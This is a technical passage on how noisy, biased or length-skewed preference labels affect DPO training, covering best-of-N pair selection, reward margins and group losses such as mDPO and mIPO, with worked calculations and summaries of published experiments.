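A round of DPO training also produces a way to score new responses, called the implicit reward. It is β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the new model M_t to its probability under the reference model M_{t−1}. Computing it requires only these two probabilities, without grading instructions or a written explanation. The response with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one in the next round.

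These labels can only reproduce what the previous round learned, but with more certainty. At the optimum of the DPO loss, the implicit reward difference for a pair is log(p̃/(1 − p̃)), where p̃ is the share of recorded labels that favour the first response. Picking the response with the higher reward keeps the sign of this difference and discards its size. For the kettle pair, random flips at η = 0.3 left response A with 54% of the labels, so the implicit reward and every new label favour A. This removes the random flips, but also the real 60:40 split of opinion. With the length bias, A had only 42% of the labels, so every new label favours B, and a bias that affected 30% of the labels in one round determines all of them in the next.

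That calculation assumes the model has learned p̃ exactly. In practice most pairs have a single label, so the model has to generalise from other pairs. The DPO model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF agreed with the labels on only 71% of clean pairs. If rankings like these were used as the next round's labels, 29% would be wrong even on clean pairs.

The formula also favours long responses. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. When M_t generates the response, each token adds a non-negative amount on average, because that average is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. Suppose the average is 0.02 per token and β = 0.1. A 200-token response then has an expected implicit reward of 0.4 and a 600-token response has 1.2, even if they are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.8 gives the longer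 response a 69% probability of being preferred. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens would remove this effect, but not a length bias that the model had learned from earlier labels.

### Checking the final answer

An answer key avoids these problems because no model has to judge the responses. If the correct label is defined as the one that favours the right final answer, errors can come only from mistakes in the key or in matching answers to it, as when a strict match rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2. But the rule used by Pang and colleagues checks only the final answer, while the model also trains on the reasoning.

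*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies six kinds of flawed solution that still reached the right answer, all from a 4-billion-parameter model. The paper illustrates one kind with a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The most common flaw, 34 of 131, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In 21 cases, the reasoning broke down and the correct result then appeared without justification, which the paper calls a miracle step. The model may have memorised some of these answers. When it had to answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws.

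How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning depends mainly on the problem's difficulty. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a manual check of a 62-billion-parameter model found flawed reasoning behind about 8% of its right answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 30% at the hardest level. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found more flawed solutions on harder sets, and drawing more samples did not remove them. Its annotators counted skipped steps as flaws, so some of these solutions may have been terse rather than wrong.

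Newer models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had picked questions on which all of the smaller model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

The pairing procedure of Pang and colleagues can make flawed solutions more common among the chosen responses than among the right answers the model generated. It reuses responses until each question has its full number of pairs, so if the model gets a hard question right only once, that response is the chosen one in every pair. Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 attempts right on one question, and 5% of those right answers are flawed. On a harder question, it gets only 1 of 30 right, with a 30% chance that the answer is flawed. On average, 5.9% of the right answers are flawed,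 but 17.5% of the chosen responses are, because both questions supply the same number of pairs.

A preference label can be correct even when the chosen response contains flawed reasoning. The rejected response has a wrong answer and usually contains a mistake too, so a grader who judged only the reasoning would often still agree with the label. By that standard, the label is reversed when the rejected response's reasoning is sound until an error at the end, such as in the last line of arithmetic. The share of flawed chosen responses is therefore closer to an upper limit on the flip rate than to an estimate of it.

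Mang and colleagues provide the best evidence that answer-only rewards affect what a model learns. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers and another on grades from a model that checked the reasoning against a list of criteria for each problem. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the copy trained on final answers solved about 58% at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only 26.7% with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. The copy trained on reasoning grades scored about 84% and 62.6%. Gemini had also written the criteria, which could favour the second copy, although a manual check found no such bias. The experiment used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, so it doesn't measure the effect on DPO. A similar effect is plausible in the method of Pang and colleagues, because their additional loss term directly raises the probability of the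 chosen response, including any flawed steps.

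## Sampling many responses and choosing the pair to compare

A labelling rule determines which of two responses is better, but the developer also has to choose which two to compare. Developers usually sample N responses to each prompt (N is often five), have a judge score them all, and train on the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The other responses go unused unless the developer switches to a loss that compares whole groups.

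Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses greatly reduces the number of labels that are wrong by chance, because the comparisons are easier, though the judge itself is no better. But models often learn less from the easiest comparisons, so the most reliable labels are not always the most useful.

### Why the extremes have fewer wrong labels

Suppose again that the quality of the responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_q, and that the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The judge mislabels a random pair of responses if the difference in errors is larger than the difference in quality and points the opposite way. The two differences point opposite ways half the time, and in half of those cases the difference in errors is larger, because both differences have the same spread. So 25% of the labels are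 wrong.

The difference between two responses' scores also indicates how reliable their label is. Half of the variance in the scores is error, so when the scores differ by G (the reward margin), quality differs by only G/2 on average, with a standard deviation of σ_q. The label is then wrong with probability Φ(−G/(2σ_q)), which is 31% for a margin of σ_q, 16% for 2σ_q and 2% for 4σ_q. The highest- and lowest-scoring of N responses have the largest margin. The following figures average the error probability over the margins that N samples typically produce.

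| Responses per prompt, N | Average reward margin | Average difference in true quality | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6σ_q | 0.8σ_q | 25% |
| 5 | 3.3σ_q | 1.6σ_q | 8% |
| 8 | 4.0σ_q | 2.0σ_q | 4% |
| 16 | 5.0σ_q | 2.5σ_q | 1.3% |
| 200 | 7.8σ_q | 3.9σ_q | under 0.02% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, so stopping early can be worthwhile. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that stops sampling once the expected improvement in the best score is too small to justify generating another response. Over seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, the rule reached about the same accuracy as a fixed 16 samples per prompt while using fewer samples, and the number it needed fell as training went on. The rule assumes that the scores are accurate. The paper also reports that real scores are roughly normal but include occasional extremely low ones, which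 matters when choosing the rejected response.

### How the same selection strengthens a bias

Now suppose that half of the variance of the judge's error is random and the other half comes from a bias toward long responses, with length unrelated to quality. The total error is unchanged, so the last column of the table stays the same. But the chosen response is now longer than the rejected one in 67% of random pairs, 86% of pairs made from the best and worst of eight samples, and over 98% of pairs made from the best and worst of 200. The average difference in length rises from 0.6 to 1.4 to 2.7 standard deviations.

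The flip rate η therefore falls while the bias in the data grows. With eight samples, 96% of the labels favour the better response, but 86% also favour the longer one, so a model can fit most of them by learning to write longer responses.

The effect is strongest on prompts where all the responses are about equally good. The scores then differ only because of length and random error, so the first calculation applies with length in place of quality. The chosen response is longer in 75% of random pairs and in 96% of the extreme pairs. Few of these labels count as serious errors, since neither response is much better, but training on them together teaches the model a consistent preference for length. Any other trait that the judge rewards has the same effect.

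### Judging the same responses several times

A developer can also keep the pair fixed and have the judge score each response several times. If all of the judge's error is random and independent between runs, averaging five scores per response lowers the error rate on random pairs from 25% to 13%. If half of the error variance comes from a bias toward longer responses, five runs lower it only to 21%, and more runs can't bring it below about 20%. In that case, averaging also raises the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer from 67% to 70%, because it removes random error that partly masked the bias.

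Scoring two responses four times each leaves 15% of labels wrong. Scoring eight responses once each and pairing the best with the worst takes the same number of judge runs and leaves 4% wrong. This comparison overstates the benefit of sampling more responses, though, because this selection avoids close pairs, whereas repeated judging makes the labels on close pairs more accurate.

The evidence from training is less favourable to repeated judging than this calculation. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9 in three ways: once at temperature zero, where the model always gives its most probable output; five times at temperature 1, taking the average; and once with the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities. They then trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. Averaged across several benchmarks, the model trained on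 the single temperature-zero scores did 1.9 points better than the one trained on five-run averages and 1.4 points better than the one trained on weighted scores.

He and colleagues suggest that random sampling adds noise to the average. This cannot explain the result for the weighted score, because that score involves no sampling and is roughly what the average would approach over very many runs. Whole-number scores may also have an advantage because they leave similar responses tied, and a tie yields no pair, whereas averages of 7.2 and 7.0 produce a label from a trivial difference.

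Some systematic errors do cancel if the developer changes the input between runs. For example, a judge that favours whichever response comes first will favour each response once if it is given the pair in both orders. He and colleagues averaged over both orders when their judge compared two responses side by side, but scoring each response separately still produced a better model, averaging 43.5 points against 41.5 for the side-by-side comparison.

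### What happens when the margin keeps growing

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that training does not improve steadily as N increases, which suggests that wrong labels are not the main obstacle. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model and trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with reference responses and corrects for the advantage of writing more.

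Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%. Training it to prefer the best response to the worst raised this to 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Longer responses do not seem to explain the decline. If they did, the raw win rate should have risen relative to the length-controlled one as the number of samples grew, but the gap shrank from 2.6 points with five samples to zero with 400.

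Xiao and colleagues then varied the pair while keeping the number of samples at 200. For each prompt they took the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and the responses closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below it. These seven positions give 21 possible pairings, which they tested on all four models. Pairing the response 2 SD above the mean with the one 2 SD below worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2% with this pairing, compared with 43.1% when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one. It reached only 34.6% when the response 2 SD above the mean was paired with the one 1 SD above, which gives a small margin.

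They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples. The table gives the win rates and, for each margin, the error rate predicted by the earlier noisy-judge model. ArmoRM's real error rate is unknown, so these predictions are only a rough guide.

| Rejected response | Win rate, best response chosen | Predicted wrong labels | Win rate, mean + 2 SD chosen | Predicted wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
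| mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | 24% | – | – |
| mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 8% | 35.2% | 24% |
| mean | 48.2% | 2% | 46.8% | 8% |
| mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 0.2% | 48.4% | 2% |
| mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 0.02% | 50.7% | 0.2% |
| worst | 42.0% | under 0.01% | 39.4% | 0.02% |

In the first five rows, the win rate climbs steeply until the predicted error rate falls to about 2% and only slowly after that, which fits the idea that wrong labels hold training back. The rows also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learns little from two responses of nearly equal quality even when the label is right, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

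Label errors should be rarest in the last row, so they cannot explain its result. The size of the margin is not enough to explain it either. If scores are normally distributed, pairing the best response with one at mean − 2 SD gives about the same margin as pairing one at mean + 2 SD with the worst, roughly five standard deviations. Yet the first pairing has a win rate of 49.1% and the second 39.4%. Using the worst response as the rejected one seems to lower the win rate. Extremely low scores like those that Wan and colleagues describe would make the worst response even less typical than the normal distribution suggests.

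Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The expected margin between the best and the worst of n responses grows roughly as 2√(2 log n) standard deviations, so they argue that the DPO loss saturates and the model overfits to outliers. But this argument substitutes the reward model's scores for DPO's implicit rewards, which start at zero whatever the scores are. The loss may still saturate quickly on these pairs because a very bad response is easy to tell from a very good one. Training loss was lowest on best-against-worst pairs, which is consistent with this. Once the model clearly separates such a pair, DPO gives the pair little weight, so further training on it has little effect.

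Another likely reason is that the model rarely writes anything as bad as the worst of 400 responses. Replacing that one response with an average one would raise the model's mean score by less than 0.01 standard deviations, while replacing every below-average response with an above-average one would raise it by 0.8. Rejecting a more typical response trains the model against a fault it often makes.

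Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for mean − 2 SD, although for normal scores it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average. The table suggests that this hardly matters. With 400 samples, the rule gave 49.1%, well above the 45.2% they obtained with the standard recipe and five samples. However, DPO with five samples had already reached 48.2% from the same starting model in results reported by the developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Two teams' versions of one recipe can thus differ by almost as much as the gain from 80 times as many samples.

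### Margins between responses from different models

*AIR* also tested margins, on more varied data. The researchers collected responses from 17 open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model they were training, and scored eight per instruction on the same scale of 0 to 9. They compared pairs with margins of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Margins of 2 or 3 gave the best average, 1.3 points above the smaller margins and 5.4 above the larger ones.

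Large margins were thus the worst choice in this experiment, whereas small margins were the worst for Xiao and colleagues. The units differ, since a margin of 1 on a ten-point scale need not correspond to one standard deviation of ArmoRM's scores, but the source of the responses may explain more of the disagreement. When 17 models contribute, a margin of 4 or more often means a competent answer is paired with a failed one from a weaker model. The quality of the responses also mattered. With the distribution of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, selecting moderate margins added only 0.5 points, while requiring high scores added 1.4.

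Another of their experiments shows more directly that a model can learn the wrong thing from labels that agree with the judge. They paired the trained model's own responses with responses from other models. When the chosen response could come from either source, the average score over three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when the chosen responses were always high-scoring ones from the model itself and the rejected ones were always low-scoring ones from other models. With the sources reversed, it fell to 15.9, slightly below the model's score of 16.9 before this training. The judge's scores supported the labels in all three cases, but in the last two the source of a response predicted its label perfectly, as with SPIN's labels, so the model could learn to recognise sources instead of quality. Pairing the best response with the worst creates a milder form of the same problem whenever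 the two differ in some conspicuous trait.

### What the model already knows

The reward margin measures the judge's confidence, but a pair's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, therefore looked at the difference in implicit reward, which reflects what the model has already learned. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a version of Llama-3-8B that had been through one round of DPO, which gives 28 possible pairs. They then chose the pair with the largest difference, the pair with the smallest, or a random pair. After this selection, a separate reward model, PairRM, labelled the chosen pair, and the experiment treated its label as correct.

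Training on the pairs with the smallest difference produced the best models, and training on those with the largest produced the worst, whether PairRM or GPT-4 evaluated them. Yet the model's implicit rewards agreed with PairRM more often on the pairs with the largest difference (63%) than on those with the smallest (55%). A correct label from outside gives the model new information when the difference is small, because the model is then close to guessing. The label adds little when the difference is large, since the model can usually make that comparison already.

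This advice depends on having a good outside judge. If the developer took the labels from the implicit reward itself, 45% of the labels on the pairs with the smallest differences would be wrong by PairRM's standard, compared with 37% on the pairs with the largest. Following the advice would then select some of the least reliable labels.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two quantities. For the optimal policy, the implicit and true reward differences are equal, so the gap between them measures how much the model still has to learn from a pair. They prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof treats each response as having its own adjustable parameter and assumes known rewards and an ideal learning rate. If a response's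 error is its implicit reward minus its true reward, a pair's gap is the difference between its two errors. Training on a pair reduces the variance of the errors across responses in proportion to the squared gap, which averages twice the variance for a random pair but is at least four times the variance for the pair with the largest gap.

If an imperfect judge replaced the known rewards, the same rule would select for wrong labels, because the gap is very large when the judge and the model strongly disagree. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The gap is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average in that dataset. Their practical formula, which they call alignment potential, ignores the direction of both preferences and subtracts only their sizes. The example then scores 6.2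 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3, so training skips it. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels markedly more often in the top tenth of pairs ranked by alignment potential than in the top tenth ranked by the original gap.

Huang and colleagues trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Because DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, they used SimPO's implicit reward, which is based on the average log-probability per token. This selection raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 and 6.2 points on the two models they tried, compared with a random 40%. It also beat selecting by the judge's margin alone or the model's margin alone.

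The proof concerns the original gap, so it does not apply to this formula. Protecting against wrong labels in this way can make training skip correct ones. If the judge had been right in the example and the model confidently wrong, the pair would also have scored 0.7, and training would have passed over a mistake that most needed correcting.

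## Comparing groups of responses instead of single ones

Picking the best and worst of many responses requires a score for each one. A developer who labels responses by which model wrote them has no scores and knows only that one model writes better responses on average. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang et al., October 2024, revised March 2025) proposes two losses for this situation, mDPO and mIPO. Each compares k responses from the better model with k from the other under a single label, because the better model's advantage shows more reliably in an average than in one response.

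Another reason for comparing groups was to train properties that only a set of responses can have. For example, 7 is an acceptable answer to a request for a random digit, but a model should not give it most of the time. A preference label that compares two single digits cannot capture this problem because it depends on how often the model gives each answer.

### The group reward and the two losses

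A model writes the k responses in a group independently, so the group's probability is the product of theirs, and by the DPO derivation its implicit reward is β times the sum of the k log-ratios. This sum grows with k. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the product with its geometric mean (the kth root of the product), which turns the sum into an average. Write the group margin as

H = (average log-ratio of the chosen group) − (average log-ratio of the rejected group).

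The two losses are the DPO and IPO losses with H in place of h:

- mDPO: −log σ(βH)
- mIPO: (H − 1/(2τ))²

With k = 1, mDPO and mIPO are exactly DPO and IPO. Keeping the product would have had the same effect as multiplying β by k in mDPO, so a group of five at β = 0.1 would have trained as if β were 0.5. In mIPO, it would have divided the target for H by k.

A group reward that averages separate rewards for each response can't account for how varied the group is. Adding a 3 makes a group of sevens more varied but not a group of threes, yet the 3 gets the same reward in both. Training with these losses can still increase variety indirectly. If the rejected groups contain too many sevens and the chosen groups don't, training lowers the probability of 7 and raises that of the other digits.

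### Estimating the loss from k responses

A label such as "the 70B model is better" describes everything that the two models might write, and k responses are only a sample of it. The ideal loss would use H*, the difference between the average log-ratios over all possible responses. Let v_w and v_l be the variances of the log-ratios within the chosen and rejected sources, and let c = 1/(2τ). The sample margin H varies around H* with variance (v_w + v_l)/k, so the squared loss is too large on average:

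average of (H − c)² = (H* − c)² + (v_w + v_l)/k.

Suppose that H* is exactly on a target of 5 and that the log-ratios in each source have a standard deviation of 2. The ideal loss is zero, but the average loss is 8 with single responses and 1.6 with groups of five. mIPO removes the excess by estimating both variances from the sample and subtracting them:

(H − c)² − (v̂_w + v̂_l)/k.

Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over possible samples equals the ideal loss. They also show that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The estimate requires at least two responses per group, because one response is not enough to estimate a variance, so single-pair IPO cannot use it. The estimate can be negative for a particular group, but this does no harm because training uses only its gradient.

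mDPO has no such correction. The function −log σ is convex, so averaging it over a varying H gives a larger value than applying it to H*. To second order, the excess is

½β² σ(βH*) σ(−βH*) (v_w + v_l)/k,

but the exact bias also depends on the higher moments of the log-ratios, so subtracting a variance cannot remove it. In the example above, with β = 0.1 and H* = 0, the excess is about 0.01 for single responses and 0.002 for groups of five, on a loss of 0.69. The bias is therefore a minor problem while the log-ratios stay this close together, and it grows with their variance.

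Wang and colleagues compared biased and unbiased estimates in a simulation that used the function f(x) = x² in place of the log-ratio and didn't train a model. The unbiased estimate had the lower error for small samples, and the difference almost disappeared for large ones. Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on how the labels arose. If a judge compared these particular k responses, the label describes that sample, and there is no wider average to estimate.

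### How often a group label is right

The claim that group labels are more reliable can be checked with the normal model used earlier for labelling by source. If the better source's mean quality is higher by d, averaging k responses from each source divides the variance of the difference by k, so the label goes against the two averages with probability

Φ(−d√k/(√2σ_q)).

When the means are half a standard deviation apart, the error rate falls from 36% for single responses to 27% for groups of three and 21% for groups of five. In the last column of the table, the gap varies between prompts. It still averages 0.5σ_q but is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5σ_q, so the supposedly better source is actually worse on 16% of prompts.

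| Responses per group, k | d = σ_q | d = 0.5σ_q | d = 0.2σ_q | d varies by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 44% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 6% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| very large | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Groups help least when the two sources are close in quality, which is usual late in iterative training. At d = 0.2σ_q, reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 135 responses per group. If the ranking of the sources changes from prompt to prompt, larger groups make the label wrong more often on prompts where the source that is weaker overall does better.

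Wang and colleagues support their claim with a bound that does not assume normal distributions. If the quality difference between two responses always lies between a and b and averages δ > 0, then by Hoeffding's inequality the better source's group wins with probability at least 1 − exp(−2kδ²/(b − a)²). The bound is weak for small groups. If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed win rate is only 2.5% with k = 5 responses per group, and reaching 95% takes about 600. The actual win rate can also fall as k grows, even though the bound rises.

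Suppose source Y always writes responses of quality 1, while source X writes one of quality 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise one of quality 0. X has the higher mean, 2 against 1, but wins only 10% of single comparisons. If we compare groups of k responses, X wins when its group's total quality exceeds k. Up to k = 19, one excellent response is enough, so X's win rate rises with k, reaching 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%. At k = 20, one excellent response only ties, so X needs two and its win rate drops to 61%. Ties are impossible at k = 21, but X still needs two excellent responses and wins only 64% of the time. As k grows further, the win rate drops each time X needs another excellent response and rises in between, tending to 100% for very large groups.

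The correct label for this pair of sources depends on what the developer values. A user who sees one response from each will prefer Y's nine times out of ten, but a developer who can generate many responses and keep the best one has good reason to prefer X. Group labels converge on the source with the higher mean, while single comparisons favour the source that usually wins. These are the same source when quality scores are normally distributed with equal variances, but real scores can have long tails. In the reverse case, a model that is usually slightly better but occasionally gives a dangerous answer wins most single comparisons but loses when the groups are large enough to include its failures.

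### What the loss does with a group

A more reliable group label doesn't make the individual responses better. If the 70B model writes one poor response among five, mDPO and mIPO still count it as part of the chosen group. Its effect on training depends on how it contributes to the gradient.

At the start of a round, when every log-ratio is zero, the mDPO gradient is

−(β/2) × (average of ∇log π over the chosen group − average of ∇log π over the rejected group).

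Ordinary DPO can instead train on the same responses as k separate pairs. Each pair then has weight β/2, and the average of the k gradients is the same expression. mIPO and IPO also start with identical average gradients. Grouping therefore has no advantage over k separate pairs in the first training step. The poor response is pushed up as far as in DPO, and the better pairs offset this by the same amount.

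The methods diverge once the model begins to distinguish the responses. DPO gives each pair its own weight, βσ(−βh), while mDPO gives every response in the group the same weight, βσ(−βH). For example, three pairs with margins of 30, 20 and −20 at β = 0.1 give H = 10. DPO's weights are 0.005, 0.012 and 0.088, so the third pair, which the model ranks opposite to its label, accounts for 84% of the total. mDPO gives all three pairs a weight of 0.027, which reduces the third pair's share to 33%. This limits the damage if the third pair's label is wrong, but slows the correction of the model's mistake if the label is right.

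For IPO the difference can be stated exactly. The average IPO loss over k pairs equals the group loss plus the variance of the pair margins:

average of (h − c)² = (H − c)² + variance of h.

With the same three margins and a target of 5, the average IPO loss is 492, of which 25 comes from the group margin and 467 from the variance. IPO lowers the first two margins and raises the third, because it pushes each pair's margin toward 5. mIPO without its correction lowers all three slightly, because it compares only their average with the target, and that average is too high.

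Averaged over random pairings, IPO's extra term is v_w + v_l, so it penalises differences in implicit reward within each source. Using groups of k responses reduces this penalty to 1/k of its size, and the corrected mIPO loss removes it on average. This is a plausible advantage when labels follow the source, because some of the 70B model's responses are better than others, and IPO works against learning that by trying to raise them all by the same amount. But without the penalty, a model could reach an average of 5 by raising the implicit reward of one chosen response by 25 and leaving the other four unchanged. The group loss is the same whichever of the five is raised, so the model can learn which responses are better only from regularities across many prompts.

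### Experiments on variety

Wang and colleagues first tested properties that only groups of responses can have. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 pairs of groups of random integers, in which only the chosen groups followed a uniform distribution over a short interval. On 100 test prompts, mIPO produced a more even distribution than IPO in 95% of cases, and mDPO did so against DPO in 80%. IPO and DPO, which compare single responses, already beat supervised fine-tuning in at least 98% of cases, so most of the improvement did not require groups. All four preference losses included an extra term rewarding the probability of the chosen numbers, because without it the model tended to produce numbers outside the requested interval.

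The second experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make portraits of people in 50 occupations, with a fifth of the occupations held out for testing. Each chosen group of six images covered both genders and three racial categories, and the rejected images came from the original generator. The measure was the probability that two images drawn at random fall in different categories, which cannot exceed 0.5 for gender or 0.67 for race. For gender, it was 0.110 with the original generator, 0.318 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.283 with DPO and 0.353 with mDPO. For race, it was 0.124, 0.454, 0.447 and 0.516, in the same order. Single-pair DPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates the balanced images. This makes sense if no individual portrait is better than another.

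For fiction, the chosen stories came from Llama 3-8B with a genre named in each prompt, and the rejected ones came from the older Llama 2-7B without a named genre. Wang and colleagues used over 8,000 prompts and trained Llama 3-8B. GPT-4o then answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the quality of each story and identified its genre. The last column of the table shows the KL divergence between the genres produced and an even mix, so a lower value means more varied genres.

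| Loss | Story quality (out of 14) | Distance from an even genre mix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.57 | 0.170 |
| mDPO, k = 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| mDPO, k = 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 |
| IPO | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| mIPO, k = 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| mIPO, k = 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Every group version beat its single-pair counterpart on both measures, but larger groups were not always better. Going from three to five responses improved quality under mDPO while making the genres less even, and did the opposite under mIPO. These experiments support using groups to increase variety, but they provide little evidence about wrong labels because the chosen groups were designed to have the desired property.

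### Labels from Llama 3 70B and 8B

In the experiment on label noise, Wang and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 70 and 8 billion parameters each write five responses to every prompt in Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. They labelled all of the 70B model's responses as chosen and all of the 8B model's as rejected. They then fine-tuned the Llama 3-8B base model on Alpaca and trained copies of it with k from 1 to 5. GPT-4o judged the resulting models against those trained with DPO or IPO on the same dataset.

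Both group losses outperformed their single-pair versions. Win rates mostly rose with k and loss rates mostly fell, except that mIPO did worse at k = 5 than the trend predicted. The paper presents these results only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to determine precisely. Wang and colleagues do not explain mIPO's shortfall at k = 5, which resembles the result of the fiction experiment, where its story quality also fell between k = 3 and k = 5. The missing variance penalty is an unlikely cause if these runs used the corrected loss, because the correction removes the penalty at k = 3 as well.

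Human ratings of Llama 3.1 models of the same two sizes imply a quality gap of about 0.47σ_q. If the gap was the same here, the labels were wrong for about 37% of single pairs and 23% of groups of five.

A further comparison used the original Alpaca training data, which Wang and colleagues describe as generated by GPT-4. mDPO on the Llama responses did worse than training on the original data when the groups were small, but better when they were larger. This suggests a developer can compensate for cheaper responses by using more of them, but again the results appear only in a chart.

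### Did the baselines see as many responses?

Training on groups of five uses ten responses per prompt, compared with two for single pairs. Wang and colleagues state that the DPO and IPO baselines in the fiction experiment used one response from each set, and they list the same batch size and 600 training steps for all four methods. In the Alpaca experiment, all methods had the same batch size and ran for two epochs. If batch size is measured in groups, as these settings suggest, mDPO at k = 5 processed five times as many responses per step as DPO.

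More responses would help even without a group loss. At the start of training, the mDPO gradient is the average of k DPO gradients, so for a given prompt it has 1/k of the variance from sampling responses. The appropriate baseline is DPO trained with all k pairs for a prompt in the same batch. Its first update would be identical to mDPO's, and any later difference would come from the loss. Wang and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their results support training on several responses per prompt but do not isolate the effect of comparing averages.

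The same problem affects the explanation based on label errors. Random flips at a rate of 37% multiply the number of labels needed by about 15, so extra pairs are especially useful at this noise level. Ordinary DPO with five times as many pairs should therefore also cope better with labels by source.

### Relabelling with GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues tested whether label noise explains why groups help. They had GPT-4o relabel 20% of the data by choosing the better response or group, for k = 1, 2 and 3, and compared training on these labels with training on the original ones.

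With the original labels, groups of two and three both beat single pairs. With GPT-4o's labels, groups of two did slightly better than single pairs, but Wang and colleagues found no overall advantage for groups. Models trained on the original labels clearly lost to models trained on GPT-4o's, though the gap narrowed as group size increased. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing groups is much better when labels are noisy, and that comparing single pairs is best when labels are clean.

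The error calculation predicts this pattern. As the groups grow, the original labels agree more often with the groups' average quality, so relabelling has fewer errors to fix. A gap of 0.47σ_q would give error rates of 37%, 32% and 28% for k = 1, 2 and 3. Measuring how often GPT-4o overruled the original labels at each k would test this directly, but the paper does not report this.

Even with perfect group labels, a response in the rejected group can be better than one in the preferred group, which explains why groups lose their advantage once the labels are clean. Suppose two sources are equally good and a perfect judge always picks the group with the higher average. If one response is drawn at random from each group, the one from the rejected group is better 25% of the time for groups of two, 30% for groups of three and 35% for groups of five. This never happens with single pairs and the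 same judge. A developer with an accurate judge should therefore use it to sort individual responses into high- and low-scoring ones before forming any groups.

The control relies on GPT-4o's labels being clean, but the paper does not check them against human judgments or an answer key. GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation, so a model trained on its preferences had an advantage whether or not those preferences were right. That advantage would exaggerate the harm done by the original labels. It matters less for the comparison between group sizes, because both models learned from the same kind of label.

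The control also doesn't settle whether extra data explains the improvement. The groups had more responses under both sets of labels but helped only under the noisy ones, so extra responses don't always help. However, extra pairs help most when labels are noisy, so they would produce the same pattern even if the group loss had no benefit.

Wang and colleagues also ran mDPO for three rounds with k = 5, using data from earlier rounds to form the preference groups. The win rate against the baseline increased each round. The chart shows only mDPO, so it is unclear whether DPO would have stalled or accumulated more errors.

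### Later group methods

Several later methods also compare groups, but most combine the responses differently. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) models drawing one response from a pool of all the responses, with probability proportional to exp(s), where s is the response's score. Training maximises the probability that the drawn response belongs to the chosen set. When each set contains one response, this probability is σ(s_w − s_l), so DPO is a special case. For larger sets, the loss compares the logarithm of each set's summed exponentials (log-sum-exp), which behaves like a soft maximum.

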